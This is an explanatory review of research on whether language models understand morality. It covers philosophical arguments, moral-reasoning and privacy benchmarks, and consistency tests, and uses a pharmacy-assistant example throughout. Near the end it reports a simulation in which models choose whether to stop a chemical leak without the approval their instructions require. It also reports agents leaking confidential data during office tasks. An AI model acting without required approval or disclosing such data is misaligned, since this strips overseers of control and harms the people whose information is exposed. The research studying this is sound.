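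Studies of moral dilemmas also disagree. *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) found that psychopathic offenders showed the same pattern of judgments as other offenders and healthy volunteers. *Utilitarian Moral Judgment in Psychopathy* (Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues, 2012) found that psychopaths were more willing than other prisoners to endorse harming one person to save several. When the dilemma involved direct personal harm, however, only psychopaths with low anxiety were more willing. A meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) found that psychopathy was only weakly related to moral judgment.

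These results count against the claim that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong. They are weaker evidence about understanding, because a person can classify an act correctly without grasping why it is wrong. Blair's finding about explanations is more relevant, since it suggests that the psychopaths gave the right verdict without thinking first of the victim. But his study was very small, and people may not mention the victim even when they could explain the wrong that way.

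Philosophers also disagree about why psychopaths behave badly. Elisa Aaltola argues that psychopaths can represent what other people feel but do not share the feeling, while autistic people tend to have the opposite difficulty and are moral agents. She infers that moral agency requires sharing feelings. Jeanette Kennett had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from autism, arguing that autistic people lack empathy and still make moral judgments. Both arguments rely on broad generalisations about very varied groups. Semler suggests that psychopaths may be moral agents who choose badly or lack motivation. Paul Litton proposes that their difficulty governing themselves rationally explains their conduct.

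Véliz can accept that psychopaths are sentient, since she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency. She also cites research linking callousness with insensitivity to pain. But everyone in these studies was conscious, so the research cannot show what a being without any experience would understand.

### Sparrow on whose dilemma it is

The objection from personal history would apply even to a machine that gave excellent advice. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treating Zack, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. Zack is a philosopher who argued for doing what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. Unsure what to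 do, Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. He follows its advice and sleeps soundly that night.

Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Brian and Charles are being sensible, and if the advice turns out wrong, they can tell themselves that they relied on a good source. In Sparrow's view, Adam has hardly thought at all, and if he comes to regret the decision, he cannot pass his remorse on to the app.

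Sparrow draws his explanation from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone with the right skills could solve Brian's problem for him, but an ethical dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. Nobody else can take over the responsibility, and the person's life and character are part of how they reason about the problem. Sparrow still thinks that ethical questions have right and wrong answers. Thinking sentimentally about an ethical question is itself a way of getting it wrong, as well as a cause of mistakes.

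The source of moral advice also matters. A remark that is profound from someone who has faced a similar decision can be banal on a tea towel. Gaita distinguishes people who "have something to say" from people who could utter the same sentences but have nothing to say. According to Sparrow, machines cannot stand behind their words because they have no lives that could show what they understand and no faces that could express it. Their advice is at best like a book's. Sparrow also argues that a machine's decisions are not decisions *for it*, because guilt could not blight its life or forgiveness transform it.

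Much of this concerns agency and authority. Only Adam can make Adam's decision, but a friend can understand why it is hard without having a father in hospital. The friend might point out that Zack repeatedly put his family before the principles he taught. If Adam learned that the friend had made up her own experience of such decisions, he would have good reason to stop trusting her, but her remark about Zack would still be true, and he could check it against his own memories. A machine could make the same remark. Sparrow accepts that theoretical advice can be useful whoever gives it, although he thinks it often fails to move people.

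His claim about shallowness does bear on understanding. Some people talk fluently about grief and miss what matters about it, and having lost someone often helps. Davidson's copy suggests that the help comes from the memories, feelings and judgment that a life leaves behind. If the copy had all of Davidson's, it could presumably see as much in Adam's situation as he could, though nothing it remembered would have happened to it. Anyone who agrees with Davidson that the copy would have no thoughts will reject this. Otherwise, the question is how much records of other people's lives can teach a machine of what a person learns by living, which is close to Graff's question about forms of life.

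### Machines that decide for themselves, or only seem to

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that machines could be moral agents in principle, though none yet is. On this account, a moral agent needs intentional states such as beliefs, adequate responsiveness to moral reasons, and autonomy. Gudmunsen argues that consciousness is not required, because people competently judge whether an individual is a moral agent without knowing whether it is conscious. The argument is restricted to non-humans to avoid the objection that we do know other humans are conscious. It is still not decisive, because people can use a concept well even when one of its conditions is hard to verify, as when they distinguish murder from an accident.

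Autonomy is the harder condition to meet. Gudmunsen describes a possible machine that responds to moral reasons but is not responsible for what it does, because it relies on moral deference. Designed systems have a similar problem, since their designers have decided too much for them. The proposed solution is to let artificial agents evolve, as artificial life researchers do with simulated organisms, so that they develop values of their own. This would partly answer Sparrow's complaint that a machine's decisions are not its own, but it would not make the machine capable of remorse.

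Autonomy matters more for responsibility than for understanding. An evolved machine might have its own values yet understand very little about the pharmacy, and a designed one might see exactly why the reminder is dangerous without being responsible for its actions. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler also allows for artificial moral agents in principle, but she argues that existing systems, including language models, lack moral understanding and the mental states needed for intentional action. She thinks handing moral decisions to them is wrong even when their answers are reliable, because it turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. She adds that a lack of consciousness would bar even a genuine artificial moral agent from some roles in the moral community.

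Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that machines can follow Kant's ethics without being moral agents. Kant held that people should act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that they could also will as a universal law. Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems cannot be moral agents in Kant's sense, because they have neither free will nor respect for the moral law. But she thinks they can imitate moral reasoning, much as a child can learn to tell the truth by imitating adults before becoming a full moral agent.

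Sanwoolu's main difficulty comes from Dancy. Causing someone pain is normally wrong, but perhaps not if it is a lawful punishment, and it is wrong again if the person punished is innocent. Kant's test applies to a maxim once someone has stated it, and does not seem to determine which of these facts the maxim should include. Sanwoolu answers that people use practical judgment to move back and forth between principles and cases. Someone who has promised to give Toby $5,000 may begin with the maxim that people should keep their promises. If Toby obtained the promise by threats, they can revise the maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress, and then test the new one.

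Sanwoolu argues that transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, have a functional equivalent of this judgment. A mechanism called self-attention calculates how much each word in a text should affect the processing of the others. This allows a transformer to distinguish "lies" meaning falsehoods in "Speak no lies" from "lies" describing a movement in "He lies down". She compares this with the way people bring a particular case under a general principle.

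The comparison shows that a machine can be sensitive to context without being a moral agent. However, a system could be good at working out what a word means but bad at working out which facts matter morally. A Kantian can also object that the equivalence leaves out feeling. *Can practical reason be artificial?* argues that on Kant's view, human beings need moral feelings, which computers lack, to recognise their obligations.

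Sanwoolu's own example leaves the question open. In 2024 she asked Google's Gemini to apply Kant's test to Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini gave his maxim as using the oven even though it wasted energy, and called his action unethical because it would use up resources if everyone did the same. As Sanwoolu notes, a Kantian would have looked for a contradiction in what Harry willed instead of adding up the consequences. When she asked for other possible maxims, Gemini suggested that Harry might not be able to afford a better oven. She takes this as a sign of simulated sensitivity to the morally relevant facts, but Gemini mentioned it only when prompted, after it had already called his action unethical.

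## How well do language models pick out and weigh what matters in a case?

Sanwoolu's exchange with Gemini was a single conversation with one model, so it cannot show whether language models usually miss morally relevant facts. Larger experiments have had conflicting results, partly because the relevant facts are pointed out in some test cases, while in others the model has to find them.

### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

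Kilov and colleagues began with 12 short moral stories from four published collections. In one, a technology reviewer called Emma must decide whether to criticise a product that might harm its users, even though her criticism could damage the company that sent it to her. They tested six models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, Llama 3.3 from Meta, and DeepSeek V3.

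For each vignette, a model had to list up to five morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, recommend an action, and name any other information that might be relevant. The researchers also gave the same tasks to 22 members of the public and selected the best human answer to each vignette. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five dimensions.

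The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of one-to-one contests. If two systems have scores β₁ and β₂, the probability that an assessor prefers the answer from system 1 is:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁ − β₂))

On a scale where human answers score 0, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which means assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 percent of the time. Every model did significantly better than people on at least one dimension, and none did significantly worse on any.

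Kilov and colleagues suspected that the published vignettes had made the task too easy. A writer who composes a moral dilemma usually leaves out irrelevant details, chooses loaded words such as "steal" or "lie", and ends with a choice between two actions. Kilov and colleagues call this "pre-highlighting". For example, almost every detail in Emma's story bears on her decision.

They therefore prepared 12 new vignettes from an unpublished collection, using GPT-4o to remove morally loaded language. In one of them, Ethan visits a family to see whether their home is suitable for a rescue cat. The story mentions the recent rain, the sound of a train and Ethan's height, as well as three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw. She tells him not to tell anyone else. The question is what he should do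 next. The story never mentions that the children may be neglected, so the reader has to notice this.

This time 586 people compared the answers, some of them written by professional philosophers. The table gives the scores on the two dimensions where the results changed most. A dash means the model did not differ significantly from people.

| Model | Identifying features: published vignettes | Identifying features: new vignettes | Weighting features: published vignettes | Weighting features: new vignettes |
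|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | – | 0.28 | – |
| o1 | 0.24 | – | 0.25 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 | 0.18 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 | – | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating the human answer at identifying features fell from about 53 percent to 41 percent. GPT-4o and o1 lost their lead over people but did not fall significantly below them. No system differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion on the new vignettes.

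The results on missing information also changed with the new vignettes. On the published ones, DeepSeek V3 (0.22), Llama 3.3 (0.20), GPT-4o (0.17) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.16) were all better than people at naming further information that might matter, but on the new ones only Gemini 1.5 Flash was. The researchers had asked every model outright what else it would be useful to know. A caller to the pharmacy does not ask this, so the assistant has to detect unprompted that it lacks information about whether the woman agreed. It also has to pick out the relevant features unprompted, whereas the models' instructions included the fact that the questions were about the moral aspects of the story.

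It is hard to tell how much of the fall in scores came from hiding the relevant facts, because the researchers also used new human answers and new assessors with the new vignettes. The models were scored relative to the human answers, so better human answers the second time would have lowered the models' scores even if the models had done equally well. The new vignettes also vary in how much they hide. One ends with the question of whether Nguyen should follow his dying grandmother's request to switch off her life support or keep her on it, which makes the moral problem as plain as Emma's.

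The philosophers' answers did no better than other people's on any dimension. Perhaps training in philosophy adds little to everyday moral judgment, or perhaps the assessors could not recognise what it adds. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that the models' style may have influenced the assessors, and that 12 stories about personal dilemmas cover only a small part of morality. Developers have since replaced all six models, so the experiment is better evidence about how to test for moral sensitivity than about how morally sensitive current models are.

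### Marking the reasoning

Comparing answers in pairs shows which is better, but not whether either is good. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to measure quality directly in *MoReBench*. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write marking schemes for 1,000 dilemmas, with 23,018 criteria in all. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend cooked. In others an AI system has to decide for itself. The experts weighted each criterion from 3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful to the answer.

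The researchers then used a language model, GPT-oss-120b, to judge which criteria each text met. The texts were mainly "thinking traces", the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Companies often publish only a summary of this reasoning, and in those cases the researchers used the summary. The table shows the percentage of criteria that each of 14 models satisfied.

| What the criteria require | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
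|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32.1 | Qwen3-235B, 69.1 |
| Reasoning clearly and systematically | 53.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 32.1 | Qwen3-30B, 71.0 |
| Explaining how the considerations bear on each other | 47.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26.9 | Qwen3-235B, 65.1 |
| Helping the person to act | 50.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 27.0 | GPT-5 mini, 71.1 |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1 | GPT-oss-120b, 72.0 | GPT-5 mini, 85.5 |

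The models did best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at relating the considerations to each other, which is the part of the test closest to weighing. Relating two considerations is harder because a model has to mention both and explain which should take priority, whereas it can avoid harmful advice by leaving things out.

A low score doesn't always mean poor reasoning, because the judge can only credit reasoning that a model writes out. Smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same company, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models need to write out steps that larger ones can take implicitly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's working came last on two of the five dimensions, but its written answers came first when Zhu and Lazar rescored those of 13 models against the same philosophers' criteria.

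Good human answers don't get full marks either. Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, and it scored an average of 0.53 out of 1. A second group, who argued well for the opposite conclusions, scored 0.55. The similar scores suggest that the marking schemes don't favour one side. Both scores are also low enough to suggest that a thoughtful person can leave out much of what a philosopher would list.

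A model may also identify a consideration but give it the wrong weight. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT Lab, the research group behind Kilov's experiments, describes a study in which Ahmad and Takemoto had 52 models choose whom a self-driving car should spare. GPT-4 tended to favour the same groups as people did, but where people favoured a group moderately, GPT-4 chose it almost every time. A test that records only which group is chosen more often would count this as agreement.

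### Writing the marking scheme

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar argued that MoReBench had underestimated the models. The philosophers had listed everything a good analysis might include, but the models had written essays, and a good essay leaves some of those points out. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave the models the philosophers' task. Each model wrote marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas, and GPT-oss-120b judged how many of the philosophers' points the schemes contained.

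| Model | Score for its essay (%) | Philosophers' points captured by its marking scheme (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The three large models included far more of the philosophers' points in their marking schemes than in their essays. If this result is sound, all three can recognise most of what philosophers think matters in a written dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are also much newer than the models Kilov and colleagues tested, though their developers have since released successors.

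The four small models in the table make this harder to interpret. They have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and are much weaker than the others at most tasks, but two of them captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Capture scores in the table differ by at most 7.8 points, compared with 18.4 for essay scores. A model with 8 billion parameters came within three points of Claude Opus 4.6 on capture, so this measure does little to separate strong moral reasoners from weak ones.

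Zhu and Lazar conclude that small models have the relevant moral knowledge too, and that later training affects how well they use it in an essay. This is plausible, since written dilemmas tend to raise familiar considerations and small models' training text includes a great deal about honesty and harm. But a list of considerations can also score well by being general. "Considers the safety of everyone affected" would fit a marking scheme for the pharmacy call, Emma's review or a collapsing bridge. A lenient judge might decide that it captured a philosopher's much more specific point about the woman's husband.

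One way to find out would be to score each scheme against the philosophers' points for a different dilemma. If a scheme for the pharmacy call captured 70 percent of the points about the bridge, most of its original score would come from general advice. If it captured 10 percent, the original score would mainly reflect what the model had picked out in the pharmacy call.

Some of Zhu and Lazar's other results suggest that generality matters. They found 2.26 times as many points that appeared only in the models' schemes as points that appeared only in the philosophers'. Most of the difference came from points about good reasoning in general, such as presenting the dilemma fairly or separating facts from assumptions. On consequences, duties and the obligations of particular roles, the numbers of such points were nearly equal, with 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers.

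Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own standard, which requires a criterion to reflect what most good answers would include. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria in more general terms and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Gemma 3 4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2.

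Some of the original criteria were clearly unfair, such as those that required an answer to make several points at once. But Chiu and colleagues had told the experts to make each criterion specific to its dilemma. A criterion for the pharmacy call might require an answer to point out that even a refusal can reveal that the woman is a customer. If someone rewrites it as "considers the woman's privacy", more answers will pass, but the criterion will no longer test whether they identify this danger. Moral sensitivity often depends on such specific facts, so higher scores after rewriting don't necessarily mean that the original criteria were at fault.

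Language models also did nearly all the judging. Chiu and colleagues had compared GPT-oss-120b's marking of answers with that of human experts, and it did fairly well, scoring at least 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. But deciding whether two marking schemes make the same point is a different task. GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, helped to decide which points were unique and which criteria to rewrite. If models share a tendency to treat general statements as equivalent to specific ones, using several of them as judges won't correct it.

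Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas and explicit moral analysis. They accept that a model could write an excellent marking scheme and still fail in a messier situation where it has to find the relevant facts itself. Their results are therefore compatible with Kilov and colleagues' finding about the new vignettes.

### Irrelevant detail that changes the verdict

A morally sensitive person also ignores facts that don't matter. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 60 morally irrelevant "distractors", half short stories and half pictures, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A typical story describes a picnic or a foul smell. The moral question comes after it, introduced by the word "Later". The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen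 families.

In one set of questions, the model chooses between an action that follows a common moral rule and one that breaks it, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run accident. Shaw and colleagues measured how strongly the model favoured the first action:

p(follows the rule) / [p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule)]

If a model gives helping the victim a probability of 0.72 and ignoring the victim 0.08, helping's share of the combined probability is 0.9. Unpleasant stories lowered this figure for Llama 3.2 3B by more than 30 percent on average, even in cases where the right choice was clear.

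Other researchers often cite that result, which is the largest for any of the models. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered Llama's figure, so much of the fall may have come from putting any story before the question. Results for unpleasant and neutral stories differed by at most a little over 10 percent in the clear cases. GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, was affected less. Unpleasant stories made it somewhat less likely to follow the rule in clear cases, but the distractors did not significantly affect how it judged other people's behaviour in two further sets of questions, one of them from Delphi's training data.

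Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help, and for some models it made the effect larger. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect but did not remove it. After a story about an untidy roommate, Qwen3 4B reasoned that the user might now be in a bad mood, which could influence their decision. This is a sensible way to predict what someone will do, but not to work out what they should do.

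Irrelevant details affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made shoppers more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made passers-by less so, though critics have questioned such findings. Shaw and colleagues also accept that what counts as morally irrelevant is open to dispute. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several changes of context that alter people's verdicts, including how close the people involved are to each other and how directly someone causes a harm. A model that considered only the act itself would pass Shaw's test but would treat a husband and a stranger alike.

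### Norms in first-person video

Even in a cluttered vignette, someone has already put the facts into words. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses video from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. The person with the camera has a reason to help and a reason to keep a safe distance. The model has to choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it.

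The test has 1,853 questions. People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7 percent, ahead of o4-mini at 50.0 percent and GPT-4.1 at 49.8 percent. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 22.1 percent, so it was using the video to answer.

Rezaei and colleagues examined a sample of 100 questions and attributed more than 70 percent of the models' errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25 percent to perception. In the pharmacy, an error in reasoning about norms would be to hear the fear in a customer's voice and still read her prescription aloud at the counter.

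The gap between people and models may be smaller than these figures suggest. The correct answers are the ones that human reviewers agreed on, which favours human participants. The models also received only one frame per second, joined into a single image, so they may have missed gestures and glances. Their developers have since released several newer models, whose moral reasoning about video may have improved along with their video processing. Still, the same kinds of model did much better on written dilemmas, which suggests that a good score on those does not show how well a model would notice what matters in a room.

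### Who may be told what

The pharmacy call is mainly about whether one person may share information with another. Researchers have built many tests of this question on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. CI-Bench, one of the earlier tests, used 44,000 artificial dialogues and emails. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports that when the relevant norm was stated, models in that test were much better at judging whether sharing was appropriate. This resembles the effect of pre-highlighting. A model may correctly apply the rule "do not discuss prescriptions without consent" when it is given the rule, but fail to apply it otherwise. According to *IDP-Bench* (2026), models in CI-Bench also struggled when a conversation covered several topics or moved from one context to another.

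*IDP-Bench* concerns information about people other than the user. In the pharmacy case, the caller wants help, and the woman who could be harmed by that help is not on the line. A system trained to satisfy the user has nobody in the conversation to remind it of her interests.

Recent tests give the model a task instead of asking for its opinion. In *CI-Work* (2026), an AI agent (a language model that can use software tools) carries out 125 office tasks. Each task involves four pieces of information the agent needs to pass on and four sensitive ones it should keep back. Rates of privacy violation ranged from 15.80 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87 percent for Grok-3, and even the lowest rate would be alarming in a workplace that handles confidential records, such as a pharmacy. The exact figures deserve some caution, because neither model is among the newest and another language model, GPT-5.2,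 both helped to write the tasks and marked the results.

An agent could avoid every privacy violation by sharing nothing, so researchers also check whether it passes on the information it should. *Capable but Careless* (2026) does this for agents that operate ordinary computer applications. A typical failure is to include more in a message than the task requires. For example, an agent that sends a courier the woman's address along with the name of her medicine would complete the task but violate her privacy.

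Models that judge these cases well may not act well, and *MPCI-Bench* (2026) points to research on the gap between models' privacy judgments and their behaviour as agents. *AgentCIScope* (October 2026) tests agents on multi-step tasks across different applications, where information may leak from one to another. *PrivacyFlow*, from the same month, reports no known existing privacy test that followed one agent through a series of tasks in a changing environment. The pharmacy's assistant needs such a test, because it may refuse to name the medicine in the morning and then send the reminder to the shared telephone in the afternoon.

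### Telling belief from knowledge

Suppose the husband tells the pharmacy, "I believe my wife has agreed to this." The assistant should accept that he believes it without concluding that she agreed. If he is wrong, the assistant should not assume he is lying. Moral judgment often depends on this distinction between what someone believes and what is true. In Harman's example, the host who poisons his guest believes he is adding sugar. Anyone who confused his belief with the fact would either overlook the poison or take him for a murderer.

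In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2025), Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on this kind of distinction with 13,000 questions. They found that every model had trouble acknowledging that a user held a false belief. Someone who sincerely says they believe something does believe it, whether or not it is true. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2 percent when the belief was true but 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from more than 90 percent to 14.4 percent.

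Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT* reports that the most recent models were more than 90 percent reliable at telling true statements from false ones. An earlier version of the study, *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), found that models scored 80.7 percent on other people's false beliefs but 54.4 percent on the user's own. This suggests that models can represent a false belief but tend to correct the user instead of acknowledging that the user holds it. Developers train models to correct falsehoods, and a model may do so even when asked only what the user believes.

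If that is the explanation, the fault may be easier to fix than a general inability to tell beliefs from facts, and newer models may already do better. The fault would still matter in the pharmacy. If the husband only says what he believes and the assistant answers "No, she has not agreed", it has misunderstood him and disclosed something about his wife.

### Which of the four steps has the best support?

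Language models' ability to pick out the facts that matter is better supported than their ability at the other three steps from the facts to the act, as long as someone has already written the case down clearly. Large models can list most of the considerations that philosophers list. Even someone who doubts Zhu and Lazar's measure can point to the published vignettes, where assessors often preferred the models' choice of features to people's. The evidence is much weaker when the relevant facts are mixed with irrelevant ones or appear only on video.

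There is less evidence on how well models gather facts. They can often name missing information when asked, but these experiments rarely test whether they would stop to ask for it unprompted. Their trouble with false beliefs also suggests that they can mishandle information from a user.

Weighing considerations is the hardest step to assess because there is often no agreed answer to compare a model's with. MoReBench deliberately allows good arguments for opposite conclusions, so it can test whether a model relates the considerations to each other but not whether it gives each the right weight. Models had modest scores for relating considerations, though their written reasoning may have understated their ability.

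The evidence is weakest for models' ability to act on their analysis. Most of the experiments end with a written answer, and in those that let models act, the models have passed on information they should have withheld. A high score for moral analysis is therefore not a good reason to let a system answer the pharmacy's telephone on its own.

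## How could anyone tell whether a machine's moral answer rests on understanding?

A model that lists the right considerations may have weighed them, or it may have reproduced the kind of list people write about such cases. In *Nature* in February 2026, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues described three difficulties in telling which it has done.

The facsimile problem is that a language model can produce text that looks like moral reasoning without doing any. The way these models work doesn't guarantee that the process behind an answer resembles the argument in it. Their training texts also contain the standard moral dilemmas and what experts have said about them, so a model may be repeating an answer from those texts.

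Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations bear on a case and affect each other, so a correct answer to one version of the pharmacy call does not show which considerations produced it. Pluralism means that reasonable people and cultures differ about morality, so there is often no single correct answer to mark against. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a worldwide effort.

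### Adversarial and confirmatory tests

Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, which try to catch a model responding to the wrong features. In one of their cases, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The son will raise the child as its father, but he is genetically its half-brother. The donor and the child's mother are not related, so this is not incest, although it sounds like it. The case does raise other questions, such as what the family will tell the child. But a model that warns about inbreeding has responded to the words for family members rather than to the facts of the case.

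Changing the form of a question can also expose a model's lack of understanding. UAB Reporter quotes Haas and colleagues on an experiment in which models gave different, even opposite, answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

Testers can use confirmatory tests to look for positive evidence that the relevant considerations produce a model's answer. They could write one pharmacy call and vary several of its details. The answer should change with what the woman agreed to or whether she fears the caller, but not with the day of the week or the caller's surname. The more combinations the model gets right, the harder it is to explain its success by memorisation.

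Failing a test is usually stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose a competent model would pass a test 90 percent of the time and an imitator 60 percent. If the two are equally likely at the start, one pass raises the probability that the model is competent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent, while one failure lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20 percent. Ten passes would raise it to about 98 percent, but only if the tests are independent. Ten rewordings of a famous dilemma are not independent, because a model that has memorised discussion of the dilemma could pass them all.

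### Verdicts or reasoning?

Most existing tests were not designed with these difficulties in mind. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' moral competence. All but one examined verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, and 10 considered whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference.

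Snoswell and colleagues argue that researchers should instead judge the quality of models' reasoning and whether their verdicts are reasonable and consistent. If thoughtful people can disagree about whether to tell a friend about his partner's affair, a test that marks one answer wrong measures conformity. They add that a good way of judging moral reasoning could also help developers train better behaviour, because models seem to understand morality better than they behave and checking an answer is generally easier than producing one.

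This is a strong case against relying on agreement with a reference answer. However, judging reasoning makes the facsimile problem more pressing, because language models are good at imitating written reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. An explanation that seems thoughtful is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and researchers need ways to test the connection between the explanation and the answer.

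### Is there a consistent ranking behind the choices?

If a model weighs wrongs against each other, its choices should fit some ranking of them. A ranking must be transitive: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choices of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast were transitive.

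Wasson and colleagues used seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, each described in one sentence. Every question presented two wrongs of different kinds and asked for the number of the worse one. They repeated the 21 possible pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 altogether. They read off the probability the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first word instead of asking each question many times.

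In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable choice in every pair. The model gave all of those choices a probability of at least 0.9 in only 8 of these 36 sets. Only 13 sets had probabilities that fitted a mixture of rankings, as they would if the model switched between several rankings, which pluralism might recommend. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking matching its more probable choices in 10 of its 12 sets.

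Swapping the two sentences should make no difference, but it changed the ranking, or where the ranking broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but ranked it sixth when the order was reversed.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. This resembles the ranking most people give. An invented example shows how averaging can create a ranking that was never there:

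| | Probability of judging A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | None, because C comes out worse than A |
| Second set | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | None, because B comes out worse than A and C worse than B |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A, then B, then C |

A study that reported only the average would credit this model with a ranking it never used.

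Wasson and colleagues had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning to read the probabilities, so the models might do better with it on. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that "worse than" is not always transitive, because different factors can matter in different comparisons. If he is right, judging A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A need not be a mistake, but his argument would not justify a judgment that depends on which sentence comes first.

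Libert and colleagues found similar instability when models had to act. In one of their three simulations, a model monitoring an industrial site had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without the approval its instructions required. They wrote each situation in five ways, keeping every relevant fact and number the same. At a single level of severity, the wording alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the difference exceeded 50 points in at least one simulation.

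Such results are strong evidence against the claim that the relevant considerations determine a model's answer. Consistency would be much weaker evidence for it, since a telephone line that refuses every caller is also consistent.

### Do the stated reasons explain the verdict?

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) doubt that a model's explanation shows what it was responding to. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including one in which Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. Other language models then sorted more than 600 replies into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles.

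The two highest stages of moral reasoning accounted for 86 percent of the models' replies, compared with about 20 percent for people. The fourth stage, which concerns law and social order, accounted for only 10 percent of the replies, compared with about half of people's reasoning. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that training has taught models to use the language of mature moral reasoning without what normally underlies it.

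The results support the claim about the models' language better than the claim about the reasoning behind it. Models learn from adults' writing, including philosophy, so there is no reason to expect them to go through the stages a child does. Two replies at the same stage can also give completely different reasons. The judges were themselves models with similar training, so they may favour the same style, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge.

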